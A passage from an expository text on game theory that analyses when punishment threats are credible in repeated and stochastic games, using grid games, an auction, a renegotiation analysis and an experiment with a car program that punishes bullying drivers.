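Bidding on the other's item always gains a bidder 50 cents, but it costs the bidder $2.50 the next day, when the other retaliates. At δ = 0.2, losing $2.50 tomorrow counts the same as losing 50 cents today, so the bidder is indifferent between intruding and not. The auction passes because this indifference makes the bidder willing to follow tit-for-tat after every history, but it would follow any other rule just as readily. A bidder with a δ of 0.2 also cares very little about tomorrow. More patient bidders would have a good reason not to intrude, but they would also have a good reason not to retaliate.

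In the grid, a player who has just taken the goal also has no reason to accept its punishment. Tit-for-tat requires it to walk to the side while the other takes the centre. Its payoffs would then alternate between −1.95 and 94, averaging about 46.0 per round. If it goes to the centre every time instead, it can expect 46.5. These are long-run averages, so patience doesn't help, and discounting makes accepting the punishment even worse because the bad round comes first.

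Player B also prefers to deviate if δ is above about 0.06. It would rather walk to the side than punish A, as long as it expects A to walk to the side too, which would return both players to 88.3. So at any δ high enough to deter a player from taking the goal, neither the punishment nor the submission that tit-for-tat prescribes is in the interest of the player who has to carry it out. The threat works in a Nash equilibrium only because neither player has to act on it.

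### Why the condition is so narrow

Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988) derived these equalities in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma* and found a reason for them that applies well beyond tit-for-tat.

Suppose A held back in the last round. B's tit-for-tat does not depend on B's own moves, so B will respond to A in the same way from now on whether B held back or contested in that round. A's best reply must therefore be worth the same in both cases. Yet under tit-for-tat, A holds back if B held back and contests if B contested. Both can be best replies only if both courses of action are worth the same to A. Kalai and colleagues call this principle subgame parity.

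They then consider all reactive strategies, in which a player responds only to the other's past moves, however far back. They prove that if B's strategy is reactive, neither player randomises, and the pair of strategies remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium when A's δ changes slightly, then both players must contest in every round. This holds for any strategy A uses, reactive or not.

The proof compares two histories in which A made the same moves and B made different ones. By subgame parity, A's total discounted payoff from then on must be the same after both. This must hold for infinitely many nearby values of δ, which is possible only if A's payoffs are the same in every later round. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of the four outcomes gives A a different payoff, so the moves that follow the two histories must also be the same. B's past moves therefore can't affect later play. Since contesting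 now doesn't reduce B's later payoffs, B contests, and A's best reply is to contest as well.

Remembering more of the opponent's moves therefore doesn't make tit-for-tat's punishments credible. A tit-for-two-tats player waits for two offences in a row before punishing, but still responds only to the opponent's moves. To make its punishments credible over a range of δ without randomising, a player also has to track its own moves, so that it can tell a contest it provoked from one it didn't.

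### What happens after a mistake

The histories that matter for subgame perfection should never occur if both players follow the plan, so one might ask why anyone should worry about them. A single mistake is enough to produce one. Suppose A means to hold back and takes the goal by accident:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Holds back | Contests by mistake | Holds back | Contests | Holds back |
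| **B** | Holds back | Holds back | Contests | Holds back | Contests |

In round 3 B punishes the slip and A accepts the punishment. But A doesn't look at its own move in round 2, so in round 4 it treats B's punishment as a new offence and retaliates. Unless there is another mistake, the two keep retaliating in turn forever. In the grid, each player's average falls from 88.3 to about 46.0, which is slightly worse than if they had fought over the centre in every round. In the simplified table it falls from 3 to 2.5, and in the auction from 3 dollars to 2.

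Another mistake may end the feud or make it worse. If the player whose turn it is to contest holds back by accident, peace returns. If the player whose turn it is to hold back contests instead, both contest until another mistake restarts the alternation. When both players are equally likely to slip on any move, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four outcomes in the long run. This is true however rare mistakes are, as long as they happen, because rarer mistakes lengthen both the spells of peace and the feuds.

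Two tit-for-tat players who occasionally make mistakes therefore average (T + R + P + S)/4 per round in the long run, the same as if they chose each move by tossing a coin. That is about 56.7 in the grid, 2.25 in the simplified table and 2 dollars in the auction.

How soon they reach this state does depend on the error rate. If each player errs on 1% of its moves, the initial cooperation lasts about fifty rounds on average, so players who meet only ten or twenty times may never notice the problem. Axelrod's matches averaged 151 rounds, long enough for it to appear. Knight and colleagues reran his second tournament with a 1% chance that any move would be flipped. The share of cooperative moves fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat lost first place. Borufsen's program, which can escape alternating retaliation and mutual defection, finished ahead of tit-for-tat but came only tenth. Knight and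 colleagues point out that the comparison is a little unfair, since many entrants would have allowed for mistakes if the rules had mentioned them.

### Generous tit-for-tat

One remedy is generous tit-for-tat. A player using this strategy always holds back after the other player has held back, but after the other has contested, it holds back with probability g and retaliates otherwise.

This shortens feuds, because each retaliation now has a chance g of being the last. If g is 1/3, a slip leads to two retaliations on average. With the simplified payoffs and slips on 1% of moves, two generous players would average about 2.97 per round in the long run, compared with 2.25 for two strict ones. Two players who have started fighting over the goal can also return to peace without waiting for a lucky mistake.

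The drawback is that a player who takes the goal on purpose also sometimes goes unpunished. Retaliation now follows with probability 1 − g, which has the same effect on the other player's incentives as multiplying δ by 1 − g. Two generous players are in a Nash equilibrium only if δ(1 − g) is at least as large as both fractions in the Nash test. For very patient players, this means g can be at most 1/3 in the simplified table, 0.8 in the auction and 0.88 in the grid. The limit is so high in the grid because the threat there is much stronger than it needs to be.

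A player who forgives too often invites exploitation. If g is 1/2 in the simplified table, an opponent who takes the goal in every second round gets 5, and then either 3 or 0 with equal chances. Its average is 3.25 per round, more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Even when g is within the limit, forgiving an opponent who contests every round whatever happens gains nothing, because the player gets S instead of P each time. It loses 1 each time it forgives such an opponent in the simplified table, and 48.45 in the grid.

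Generosity gave a slight advantage in a field made up mostly of Axelrod's entrants. When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with some newer strategies added and no errors, generous tit-for-tat with g = 0.33 came third, averaging 2.819 per move, and tit-for-tat came fourth, averaging 2.812.

Generosity does little to make the punishment credible. A generous player is supposed to choose at random between retaliating and forgiving, but it is willing to do so only if both are worth the same to it. If the threat of retaliation is more than enough to stop A from taking the goal, it is also more than enough to stop B from contesting the goal as a punishment, so B would rather forgive every time than risk A retaliating in turn.

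The two options are worth the same only when g is exactly at its limit. Even then, the rule is subgame-perfect only in games like the auction, where contesting gains a player the same amount whatever the other does. In the auction, forgiveness does widen the range, because for any δ above 0.2 some rate of forgiveness makes the rule subgame-perfect. Bidders with a δ of 0.5, for example, would have to forgive exactly 60% of intrusions. If they forgave 59%, a bidder would prefer not to retaliate at all after the other bid on their item, and if they forgave 61%, both would do better to intrude.

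## When does the punisher want to carry out the threat?

After an offence, tit-for-tat sends one player to the side of the grid, even though that player would do better to contest the centre. If both go to the centre instead, neither can gain by choosing differently in that round. This is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, so it is the easiest kind of punishment to make credible.

Suppose that after any offence both players contest the goal in every later round. Once this has started, neither player's action affects what the other does later, so each only has to choose its best action for the current round, which is to contest. Fudenberg and Maskin credit the general theorem to Friedman (1971). If an arrangement gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does, sufficiently patient players can sustain it in a subgame-perfect equilibrium by playing that stage-game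 equilibrium forever after any deviation.

In the prisoner's dilemma this strategy is called grim trigger. Under the definition in the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games*, even the player who deviated first must keep defecting, so the punisher can expect the other player to defect.

In the grid, permanent contest holds each player to its security value, so no punishment could be harsher. In other games, the stage-game equilibrium may give a player too high a payoff for a return to it to work as a threat. Suppose two firms without costs choose how much to sell, and the price is 2 minus the total quantity. In the stage-game equilibrium, each earns 4/9. If one firm sells 1 and the other sells 1/2, they earn 1/2 and 1/4. (Economists call this the Stackelberg outcome, after a model in which one firm commits to its quantity first.) The smaller firm would earn more in the stage-game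 equilibrium, so the threat of returning to it can't deter that firm from deviating. Fudenberg and Maskin mention the Stackelberg outcome as one that Friedman's theorem doesn't cover.

### Three repairs of tit-for-tat

Permanent contest is credible but unforgiving, since a single slip lowers each player's payoff by 41.8 a round forever. Two milder rules also fix tit-for-tat's credibility problem. Under all three rules, a player must consider its own past moves as well as the other player's. The thresholds below follow from the payoffs of the three games and the one-shot deviation principle.

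**Permanent contest.** This is the folk theorem's punishment, which deters a player from taking the centre if δ is at least about 0.12.

A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action if it earned T or R and switches if it earned P or S. Suppose A takes the centre while B goes to the side. A did well, so it repeats, and B did badly, so it switches. They fight over the centre in the next round, both do badly, and both switch, which restores peace. A gains 5.7 by taking the centre but loses 41.8 in the next round, which deters it if its δ is at least 0.14. If B shirks the fight, it gets −1.95 instead of 46.5 and only postpones the fight, so it never wants to shirk.

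**Penance.** Under contrite tit-for-tat, the offender goes to the side for one round while the victim takes the centre, and then both hold back. Unlike an ordinary tit-for-tat player, the offender doesn't treat this punishment as a new offence. The victim wants to punish, because it gets 94 instead of 88.3. The offender is now the one tempted to deviate, because it gets −1.95 by accepting the penance and 46.5 by fighting. If it fights, it still owes a round of penance, so it gains 48.45 now and loses 90.25 in the next round, when it gets −1.95 instead of 88.3. It accepts the penance if δ is at least 48.45/90.25, or about 0.54. Deterring the original offence takes a δ of only 0.06.

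| Smallest δ at which the rule is subgame-perfect | Grid | Auction | Simplified table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent contest | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| One contested round, then peace | 0.14 | 0.25 | None |
| Penance | 0.54 | 0.2 | 0.67 |

In the simplified table, one contested round does not deter the offence, because the offender loses 2, the same amount the offence gained, and the loss comes later. Two contested rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and three are enough if it is at least 0.54. Each extra round lowers the threshold towards 0.5, the threshold for permanent contest.

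Penance is easiest in the auction, where giving way costs a bidder only 50 cents more than fighting back. Relative to the alternatives, it is hardest in the grid, where the player who gives way gets nothing.

The two milder rules also split the loss from a slip differently. In the grid, the pair loses about 168 over two rounds if a contest follows and about 169 if penance follows. But after a contest, the player who slipped has 140.5 and the other has 44.6, while after penance each has 92.

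### When punishing hurts the punisher

In these repairs, the punisher's part is already its best action for the round. But in "Destroy the World", each round of R lowers Bob's payoff by at least 12, so he will carry out his threat only if later rounds make up for the loss.

If payoffs are long-run averages, Bob loses nothing by punishing Ann for a finite time. A finite punishment is enough because it only needs to cancel what Ann gained, and Bob can punish her again if she offends again. Fudenberg and Maskin attribute the folk theorem for this case to Aumann and Shapley and to Rubinstein. The theorem requires no minimum level of patience, but Bob is indifferent between punishing and not punishing.

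Rubinstein also considered a stricter way of comparing payoffs without discounting, the overtaking criterion, under which finite losses do count. A punisher who shirks must then expect punishment as well, and so must anyone who shirks that second punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin give a game in which this chain breaks down once players discount the future:

| | II plays C | II plays D |
|---|---|---|
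| **I plays C** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **I plays D** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each player's security value is 0. By the folk theorem, the players could therefore sustain an average of 0.1 each by both playing C in 55% of rounds and both playing D in the rest, though they would have little reason to want this. Suppose a shared random signal determines which action both should play in each round. When the signal is D, a player gains 1 by playing C instead. To cancel this gain, the other player must play D for ten rounds, holding the offender to 0 per round instead of 0.1.

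The punisher loses 2 in each of those rounds. Without discounting, deterring it from shirking would take a punishment of about 220 rounds, deterring anyone from shirking that punishment would take another of about 4,600 rounds, and players can extend the chain as far as they like. But if δ is below 1, distant rounds count for almost nothing, so beyond some point a longer punishment is hardly any more severe. Fudenberg and Maskin show that no δ below 1 is high enough to support the whole chain.

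Their solution for two players is for each to hold down the other's payoff at the same time, for a fixed number of rounds, and then return to cooperation. If either player fails to punish, the punishment starts again. In the game above, one round in which both play D is enough. A player who plays C in that round gains 1, but must then go through another round at −1 instead of returning to an average of 0.1. This loss of 1.1 comes one round later, so the player chooses D if δ is at least 0.91. The same δ deters the original offence.

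The method also makes Bob's threat credible. After Ann plays D, there is one punishment round in which she plays D again and Bob plays R. If both comply, they return to U and L. Bob could play L in the punishment round and get 2 instead of −10, a gain of 12. The punishment would then start again, and he would get −10 in the next round instead of 5, a loss of 15. He therefore carries out the threat if δ is at least 12/15, or 0.8.

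Ann is much easier to deter. She gains 1 from her offence and loses 5 in the next round, so a δ of 0.2 is enough. If both players have a δ between 0.2 and 0.8, the threat of punishment would stop Ann if she believed it, but she has no reason to.

Bob's own payoffs also limit how long the punishment can last. He can guarantee himself 2 in every round by playing L (his security value), so he will punish only if the punishment and the peace that follows are together worth at least that much to him. He will accept up to two rounds of R if δ is 0.9, and up to twenty-two if it is 0.99. A punishment therefore has to be long enough to cancel the offender's gain, but short enough that the punisher prefers it to his security value.

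### One punishment for each player

Restarting the same punishment removes the need for ever longer ones. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, turned this into a general method for players who don't randomise. He describes a strategy profile as an initial path of play and a set of punishment paths. A two-player game needs only three paths: the cooperative plan, a punishment for A and a punishment for B. If A departs from any of them, including its own punishment, A's punishment starts from the beginning.

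Such simple profiles can sustain any equilibrium outcome that more complex ones can. If some credible punishment deters A from an offence, the worst credible punishment for A deters it too. That worst punishment is itself an equilibrium, so the players are willing to carry it out whatever A did to trigger it. To verify that a profile is an equilibrium, it is enough to check that neither player would gain by departing once at any point on any of its paths.

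How harsh a credible punishment can be depends on the game. Lambson (1987), in *Optimal Penal Codes in Price-setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, found that credible punishments can reduce the payoffs of price-setting firms with limited capacity to their security values.

The argument assumes that players move simultaneously once per round. Mailath, Nocke and White, in *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, show that it can fail when each round is a game with several moves. Some outcomes then need punishments that depend on what the offender did as well as who it was. The other players may notice the offence partway through a round, so the rest of that round is part of the punishment. In the grid, they can respond within the round if a player fights for the cell beside the goal on the first turn, but not if a player enters the goal early, because that ends the round.

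When the punishment is random, the punisher may also be unwilling to randomise as required. In the example used for Littman and Stone's Godfather rule, the row player had to play Top with probability 4/7. The column player sees which row is played, but not whether the row player randomised correctly. If one row has a higher payoff in that round, the row player will be tempted to choose it every time. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by adjusting later rewards according to the actions played, so that the punisher is willing to use each of them.

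They also consider a game with a known number of rounds, in which each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is not rational and will hold back until someone takes the centre, then contest in every remaining round, even near the end. A rational player may then hold back too, to avoid revealing that it is rational. For the grid, a bound in their proof implies that both players hold back as long as at least 229 rounds remain if the chance is 1%, or at least 22 rounds if it is 10%.

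This produces cooperation in finitely repeated games, but it doesn't narrow down the possible outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin show that varying the kind of irrationality players suspect can produce any outcome the infinitely repeated game allows.

### Why three players are harder

Three players may be unable to hold one another to their security values at the same time. In an example from Fudenberg and Maskin, three players each choose between two actions. Each player gets 1 if all three choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions, so every security value is 0. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff below 1/4, however patient they are.

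In every round, there is an action that at least two of the three players each choose with a probability of at least 1/2. The third player can choose it too and get an expected payoff of at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Let w be the lowest average payoff that any equilibrium gives. By deviating, that player gets at least 1/4 now and at least w afterwards, so w can't be lower than (1 − δ)/4 + δw. This means w is at least 1/4.

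Rewards for punishing can't help here, because the three players always get the same payoff. Any reward for the two punishers would also reward the offender.

Fudenberg and Maskin therefore assume that players' payoffs can vary independently, a condition known as full dimensionality. Their equilibrium then works as follows:

1. Everyone follows the cooperative plan until one player, say A, departs from it.
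2. The others hold A to its security value for long enough to cancel its gain.
3. Everyone then moves to a new plan, which pays each player except A a small bonus in every later round.
4. If anyone departs from the punishment or from the new plan, that player becomes the target and step 2 starts again.

B may lose a lot by punishing A, but only for a limited time, whereas the bonus continues forever. A bonus of 0.5 a round is worth about 50 in total if the discount factor δ is 0.99, and about 500 if δ is 0.999. Sufficiently patient players will therefore carry out the punishment, however much they lose by doing so. If B doesn't punish A, it loses the bonus and becomes the next target.

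Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, later relaxed the assumption. They required only that no two players have equivalent payoffs, because it would be impossible to reward one such player without rewarding the other.

### Threats in the other four grids

Munoz de Cote and Littman tested their algorithm on four grid games besides the prisoner's dilemma. Their players average payoffs over all rounds, so carrying out any finite punishment would not lower the punisher's long-run average. For a player who discounts future payoffs, the loss from punishing differs a good deal across the four games.

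| Grid | Payoff to each under the cooperative plan | Payoff to each if both play defensively | Punishment | What the punisher gets from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 78.7 | 0 | Stand still | 0, but moving alone would be worse |
| Coordination | 82.8 | 0 | Block the other's goal | Loses its own chance to score |
| Chicken | 83.6 | 43.7 | Take the centre | 88.3 |
| Asymmetric | 37.2 | 0 | Described only for B against A | Unclear |

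In "compromise", neither player can reach its goal unless the other steps aside. If one stands still, the other gains nothing by moving and incurs step costs, so it should stand still too. Standing still is therefore a stage-game equilibrium that gives both players 0, and Friedman's theorem applies. No player can get more than 100 in a round, so a permanent standstill would deter any offence if δ is at least about 0.23.

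In "coordination", where the players have to pass each other, either can block the other, but only by giving up its own goal. If the blocked player stops trying and stands still, the blocker would do better to walk to its goal and score. The blocker, like Bob, would therefore be worse off carrying out its threat. The threat is also unnecessary, because passing without a collision is already an equilibrium of a single round.

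In "chicken", both players prefer the central path, but a player who expects the other to take it would rather use a slower side passage. One equilibrium of a single round gives the player in the centre 88.3 and the other 43.7. Under the cooperative plan, the player who goes through the centre first waits beside the goal for the other, and they score together for an average of 83.6.

Suppose A rushes into the goal without waiting. In the next round, B punishes A by taking the centre, and A uses the side passage. Neither would gain by doing anything else in that round, and B earns about 5 more than it would from cooperating. A gains about 5 by rushing and loses about 40 in the punishment round, so by this arithmetic a δ of about 0.13 is enough to deter A.

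The "asymmetric" grid is harder to assess. Munoz de Cote and Littman explain how B can deny A both goals. A can't reach its near goal on the right without B's cooperation, and if A heads for its far goal on the left, B can follow and reach its own goal first. The paper also reports a defensive payoff of 0 for B, but doesn't describe how A would hold B to it.

The cooperative plan in this grid requires more of B than of A. In about nine rounds out of ten, both go left, which is an equilibrium of the single-round game, and A gets 32.1 and B gets 42.1. In the remaining rounds, B moves out of the way and gets −10, while A collects 85 from its near goal. B is tempted to skip those concessions. If A responded by going left with B every round, B would benefit, getting 42.1 a round instead of an average of 37.2. A would have to threaten something worse, and the paper's description of the grid doesn't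 establish whether A would want to carry out that threat.

### Punishing no more than necessary

Holding an offender to its security value may be a much harsher punishment than the offence requires. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a later paper by Littman with Cooper, Lee and colleagues, describes an alternative in which the punisher gives up less of its own payoff. In a Stackelberg punishment, the punisher sets a cap on the offender's payoff. It then chooses the policy that is best for itself among those that keep the offender below the cap, assuming that the offender makes the best reply. Without a cap, this is the best policy for a player who can commit first.

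If Ann has gained 1 and both players value the next round almost as much as the current one, Bob only needs to hold her to 4 in the next round instead of 5. He can do this by playing R with a probability of 1/3. Ann's best reply is D, which gives her 4 on average and Bob −2. Since Bob gets 5 in peace, punishing her this way lowers his payoff by 7 instead of 15. He would still do better in that round by playing L with certainty, which would give him 2, so he needs a reason from later rounds to carry out the punishment.

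In the prisoner's dilemma grid, A prefers the centre whatever B does, so if B contested less often, A would get more and B would get less.

Cooper and colleagues tested the idea in an online game in which a participant and a program each drove a car toward a one-lane bridge from opposite sides. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took to cross. In each of 20 rounds, one car started closer to the bridge and had the right of way. A participant could "bully" the program's car by driving onto the bridge out of turn and forcing it to back off.

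In the control group, the program always backed off to avoid a collision. In the experimental group, it also backed off when the participant bullied it, but punished the participant in the next round. If the participant then respected the right of way, the program returned to normal driving.

Cooper and colleagues capped the participant's earnings in a punishment round at 2 cents. Under the resulting policy, the program drove onto the bridge first, blocked it for 18 seconds and then moved on. The harshest punishment would have been to block the bridge indefinitely, and the program would have earned the most by always crossing first at normal speed.

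The control group had 18 participants and the experimental group had 37, and around 15% of each never bullied the car. The other 16 control participants all bullied the car more than once. Of the 31 experimental participants who tried it, 14 stopped after one attempt and 17 did it again. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). In a survey afterwards, 32% of the control group called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the experimental group.

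Part of the effect may have come from the horn. The car honked while it was being bullied and throughout each punishment round, and the researchers found informally that people did not understand the car's behavior without the honking. They say that further experiments would have to separate the effect of the horn from that of the punishment. The experiment showed that many people respond to such a punishment. Blocking the bridge delayed the program's own car too, but the program punished automatically, so the experiment did not test whether a punisher would choose to carry out the threat.

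### Would both players rather forget the offence?

Subgame perfection requires that neither player wants to abandon a punishment alone, but both might still want to abandon it together. Suppose A has taken the centre and the two now face permanent contest, at 46.5 a round each. B could propose that they overlook the offence and go back to 88.3, and both would gain by agreeing. But if A expects B to propose this, the threat of contest does little to deter A from taking the centre.

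In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) develop this objection for players who can talk after each round. They find it inconsistent to explain cooperation by a credible threat of permanent conflict, since players who believe cooperation is possible won't give it up just because one of them once cheated.

Their test compares how play would continue under the same equilibrium after different histories. The equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of these continuations is better for both players than another. Permanent contest fails because both players prefer the continuation that follows when nobody has offended. One contested round followed by peace also fails, because each player would gain 41.8 if both skipped the contested round.

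Under penance, the punisher wants to carry out the threat. After A's offence, B stands to get 94 while A goes to the side. If A proposes that they forget the offence, B refuses, because accepting would give it only 88.3. A would like to renegotiate but has no offer within the equilibrium that B would prefer.

For patient players, Farrell and Maskin turn this into a general condition. To punish A, the players need a pair of actions that gives B at least as much as cooperation does and leaves A with less than its cooperative payoff, even if A makes its best reply. In the grid, B goes to the centre and A to the side. B gets 94, more than the 88.3 from cooperation, and A's best reply would earn it only 46.5. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in the proof that the condition is sufficient and repaired it with slightly more demanding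 conditions. Penance in the grid doesn't depend on that proof, because one can check its few continuations directly.

Early drafts of this work claimed that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma would not survive renegotiation. *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (van Damme, 1989) showed that it does. In reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) added that it survives for the same values of the discount factor δ as when renegotiation is impossible.

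That is right for the payoffs in their longer paper (3, 2, 0 and −1), where permanent contest and penance both need a δ of at least 1/3, and for the auction, where both need at least 0.2. In these two games, contesting gains a player the same amount whatever the other does. In the grid, it gains far more against an opponent who contests, so the two thresholds differ. Grid players with a δ of 0.3, for example, could sustain cooperation by threatening permanent contest, but not with this form of penance.

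The other grids also differ in whether the punishment is safe from renegotiation. In "chicken" it is, because B earns 88.3 from punishing A and would lose by forgiving A. Both agents in "compromise" would rather return to a payoff of 78.7 than continue the standstill, so they have a reason to renegotiate.

In some games, no punishment satisfies the condition. Farrell and Maskin give a version of stone, scissors, paper in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they tie. Two players could average 1/2 each by taking turns to win. But any way of playing that would reward the punisher also lets the offender do as well by making its best reply. If the players can renegotiate, they can sustain only the 1/3 each that they would get by playing at random.

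Weak renegotiation-proofness compares only continuations of the same equilibrium. Farrell and Maskin also define a stronger version, which rules out an equilibrium if both players would prefer another weakly renegotiation-proof one. In the grid, going to the two sides would fail this stronger test if the players are patient enough, because taking turns waiting beside the goal gives each player about half a point more per round, and penance can support that plan too.

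The weight of the objection depends on how much past behaviour can determine what players do next. If players always ignored the past because it no longer affects their payoffs, no threat would work. Subgame perfection lets the past lead them into a fight that both would rather avoid. Farrell and Maskin take a middle position, in which an offence can decide which player gets the better deal from then on but can't make both accept a worse one. This position is most persuasive when the players can talk. Two bidders who aren't allowed to communicate, or two agents whose only signals are their moves on a grid, may have no way to agree to forget an offence, which makes a threat of mutual contest harder to undo.

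## What changes when a deviation alters the situation that follows?

Munoz de Cote and Littman's grid resets after every round, so a grab leaves B's threat as strong as before. B can still reach the goal as quickly as A can, and a fight there still cuts A's payoff to 46.5.

In many situations, players don't return to the same starting point each round. If one fishing fleet empties a shared bay, there are no fish left to fight over next season. A's deviation can also put A in a better position or leave B too weak to respond. B may then be willing to punish A but unable to do it much harm.

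### When the punisher is late or disabled

Suppose that two players with the simplified payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) no longer return to their starting positions. After A takes the goal, B needs several rounds to get back into place, and both earn 3 a round until it does. If B could start contesting at once and never stopped, A would hold back if δ is at least 0.5. If B needs five rounds first, δ has to be at least 0.78, and if B needs ten, at least 0.84. A loses just as much in each round of the fight, but gives those losses less weight because they come later.

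A grab that can disable B is harder to deter. Suppose it disables B with probability q, and A then takes the goal unopposed for 5 in every later round. Otherwise B contests forever and A gets 1 a round. Compared with peace, A gains 2 in each later round if B is disabled and loses 2 if it isn't. If q is 1/4, A holds back when its δ is at least 2/3. If q is 1/2 or more, A takes the goal whatever its δ. Above 1/2, greater patience makes the grab more attractive, because A gives more weight to the later rounds, when B may be disabled.

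### The general test

To test a threat in a stochastic game, one has to compare the states that complying and deviating lead to. Let V(s) be A's total discounted payoff from state s if both players follow the cooperative plan, and W(s) its payoff from s once the punishment has started. Suppose that complying now leads to state s′ and deviating leads to state s″. (If the next state is random, V and W are averages over the possible states.) The threat deters A if

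gain from deviating now ≤ δ[V(s′) − W(s″)].

In an ordinary repeated game there is only one state, and if the punishment is to hold the offender to its security value forever, this is the folk theorem condition from the first section. With several states, the fall in A's future payoff has two parts:

V(s′) − W(s″) = [V(s′) − V(s″)] + [V(s″) − W(s″)].

The first bracket is the harm that A's deviation does to A's own prospects, even if B overlooks it. It is negative if the deviation leaves A better placed than before. The second bracket is what A loses from B's punishment, starting from the situation the deviation created.

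The inequality must hold in every state the plan can pass through, because the temptation to deviate may be small in one state and large in another. For the threat to be credible, the punishment must itself be an equilibrium from every state in which it could begin or continue.

In a repeated game, such a punishment is easy to find, because the players can repeat an equilibrium of the stage game. *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2009) points out that this does not work when the state changes, because an action that is best for the current round may lead to a bad state. The paper credits Fink (1964) and Takahashi (1964) with showing that every discounted game with finitely many states and actions has an equilibrium in which each player's action depends only on the current state. Players can credibly use such an equilibrium as a punishment,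 as Friedman's theorem uses a stage-game equilibrium, but it is not guaranteed to be bad for the offender from the state the offence leads to.

### A prize that disappears

The following game is illustrative and doesn't come from a published analysis. While the prize is available, the payoffs are those of the simplified table. If at least one player goes for the prize, it is gone in the next round. Until it returns, both players earn 3 a round and have nothing to decide. At the end of each round without the prize, it returns with probability ρ. Each player's strategy is to hold back until someone goes for the prize, and from then on to go for it whenever it is available.

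This threat is credible because, when both players are supposed to contest, a player who holds back gets 0 instead of 1, and the prize disappears either way.

Whether the threat deters a grab depends on how long the prize stays away. Let w be how much less a player gets in total, compared with 3 in every round, once permanent contest has begun and the prize is standing. Let g be the same loss counted from a round in which the prize is gone. A contested round costs the player 2 and removes the prize, so

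w = 2 + δg.

A round without the prize costs nothing by itself, and the prize then returns with probability ρ, so

g = δ[ρw + (1 − ρ)g].

Solving the two equations gives g = 2δρ/[(1 − δ)(1 + δρ)]. A player who takes the prize gains 2 now and loses δg later, so it holds back if δg is at least 2. This requires δ to be above 1/2 and

ρ ≥ (1 − δ)/[δ(2δ − 1)].

Since ρ can't be more than 1, δ has to be at least 0.71 even if the prize is away for only one round each time, compared with 0.5 in the ordinary repeated game.

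| δ | Smallest ρ at which the threat works | Longest average absence (rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 7.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.06 | 17 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 97 |

If the prize never returns (ρ = 0), nothing deters A from grabbing it, because A gets 5 and then 3 forever, which is better than 3 forever at any δ.

A harsher threat wouldn't help. B already holds A to its security value from both states by contesting whenever the prize is there, so no equilibrium can keep the two players from taking the prize when ρ is below these values. To hold back at a lower ρ, they would need a larger gap between the payoffs from peace and conflict. With the grid's payoffs, where a grab gains 5.7 and a contested round loses 41.8, players with a δ of 0.9 could tolerate the prize being absent for an average of about 58 rounds instead of 7.

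The example also depends on what a fight does to the prize. Suppose the players block each other when both contest, so the prize stays where it is. The punishment is then much heavier because the fighting continues in every round. If B carried it out, it would deter A at δ = 0.9 even if ρ were only about 0.014.

But B wouldn't carry out the threat. Giving way once lowers B's payoff in that round from 1 to 0, but it lets A take the prize, which ends the fighting until the prize returns. At δ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, this break is worth about 6.4 to B. When the opponent contests, contesting is the best reply only if ρ ≥ 3 − 1/δ, which is impossible for δ above 1/2. The threat needs a δ of at least 0.62 to deter anyone, so no δ meets both conditions. The payoffs within a round are still those of a prisoner's dilemma, which made permanent contest credible in the ordinary repeated game. Here, both players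 benefit when the prize is gone, and the punisher can bring that about by giving way.

Penance still works in this version. After A's grab, the players wait for the prize to return, B takes it while A holds back, and then they go back to peace. B prefers taking the prize to forgiving A. A accepts the penance if δ is at least 1/3, because fighting would only postpone it. A loses 3 in the penance, more than the 2 it gained from the grab, but the loss comes later, so at a δ of 0.9 the penance deters A only if ρ is at least about 0.32.

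### When the damage is the punishment

In the example so far, losing the prize hurts nobody. If losing it does hurt, the first bracketed term of the general test is positive, and A has a reason to hold back that doesn't depend on B.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game of this kind. Two players each choose whether to pay a cost c to give the other a benefit. The benefit is b_A in a productive state and a smaller b_B in a degraded one. The next round is productive if both players pay and degraded if either refuses.

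They find two cooperative rules that hold up, and neither requires any memory beyond the current state:

- Both players cooperate in the productive state and refuse in the degraded one. This holds if δ > c/b_A.
- Both players always cooperate. This holds if δ > c/(b_A − b_B).

Under the rule of always cooperating, a player who refuses once saves c in that round. The next round is less productive, so the player receives b_B instead of b_A and loses b_A − b_B, even though the other player cooperates as before rather than punishing the refusal. The round after that is productive again.

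If cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and the benefits are 3 and 1.5, unconditional cooperation needs a δ above 2/3, while the rule of refusing in the degraded state needs only a δ above 1/3. That rule's punishment is heavier because one refusal leads to a degraded state in which both players refuse forever. Like permanent contest, it never recovers from a mistake. In Geng and colleagues' simulations, agents that began by refusing and occasionally tried actions at random consistently learned to cooperate in both states.

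If the degraded benefit were 2 or more in this example, the condition for unconditional cooperation would fail at every δ below 1, because the damage would be too small to outweigh the cost of cooperating.

Both rules are Markov policies. Such policies could not keep the players away from the centre of the grid, but they work here because the state records whether someone refused in the last round, so players who respond only to the state also respond to any refusal.

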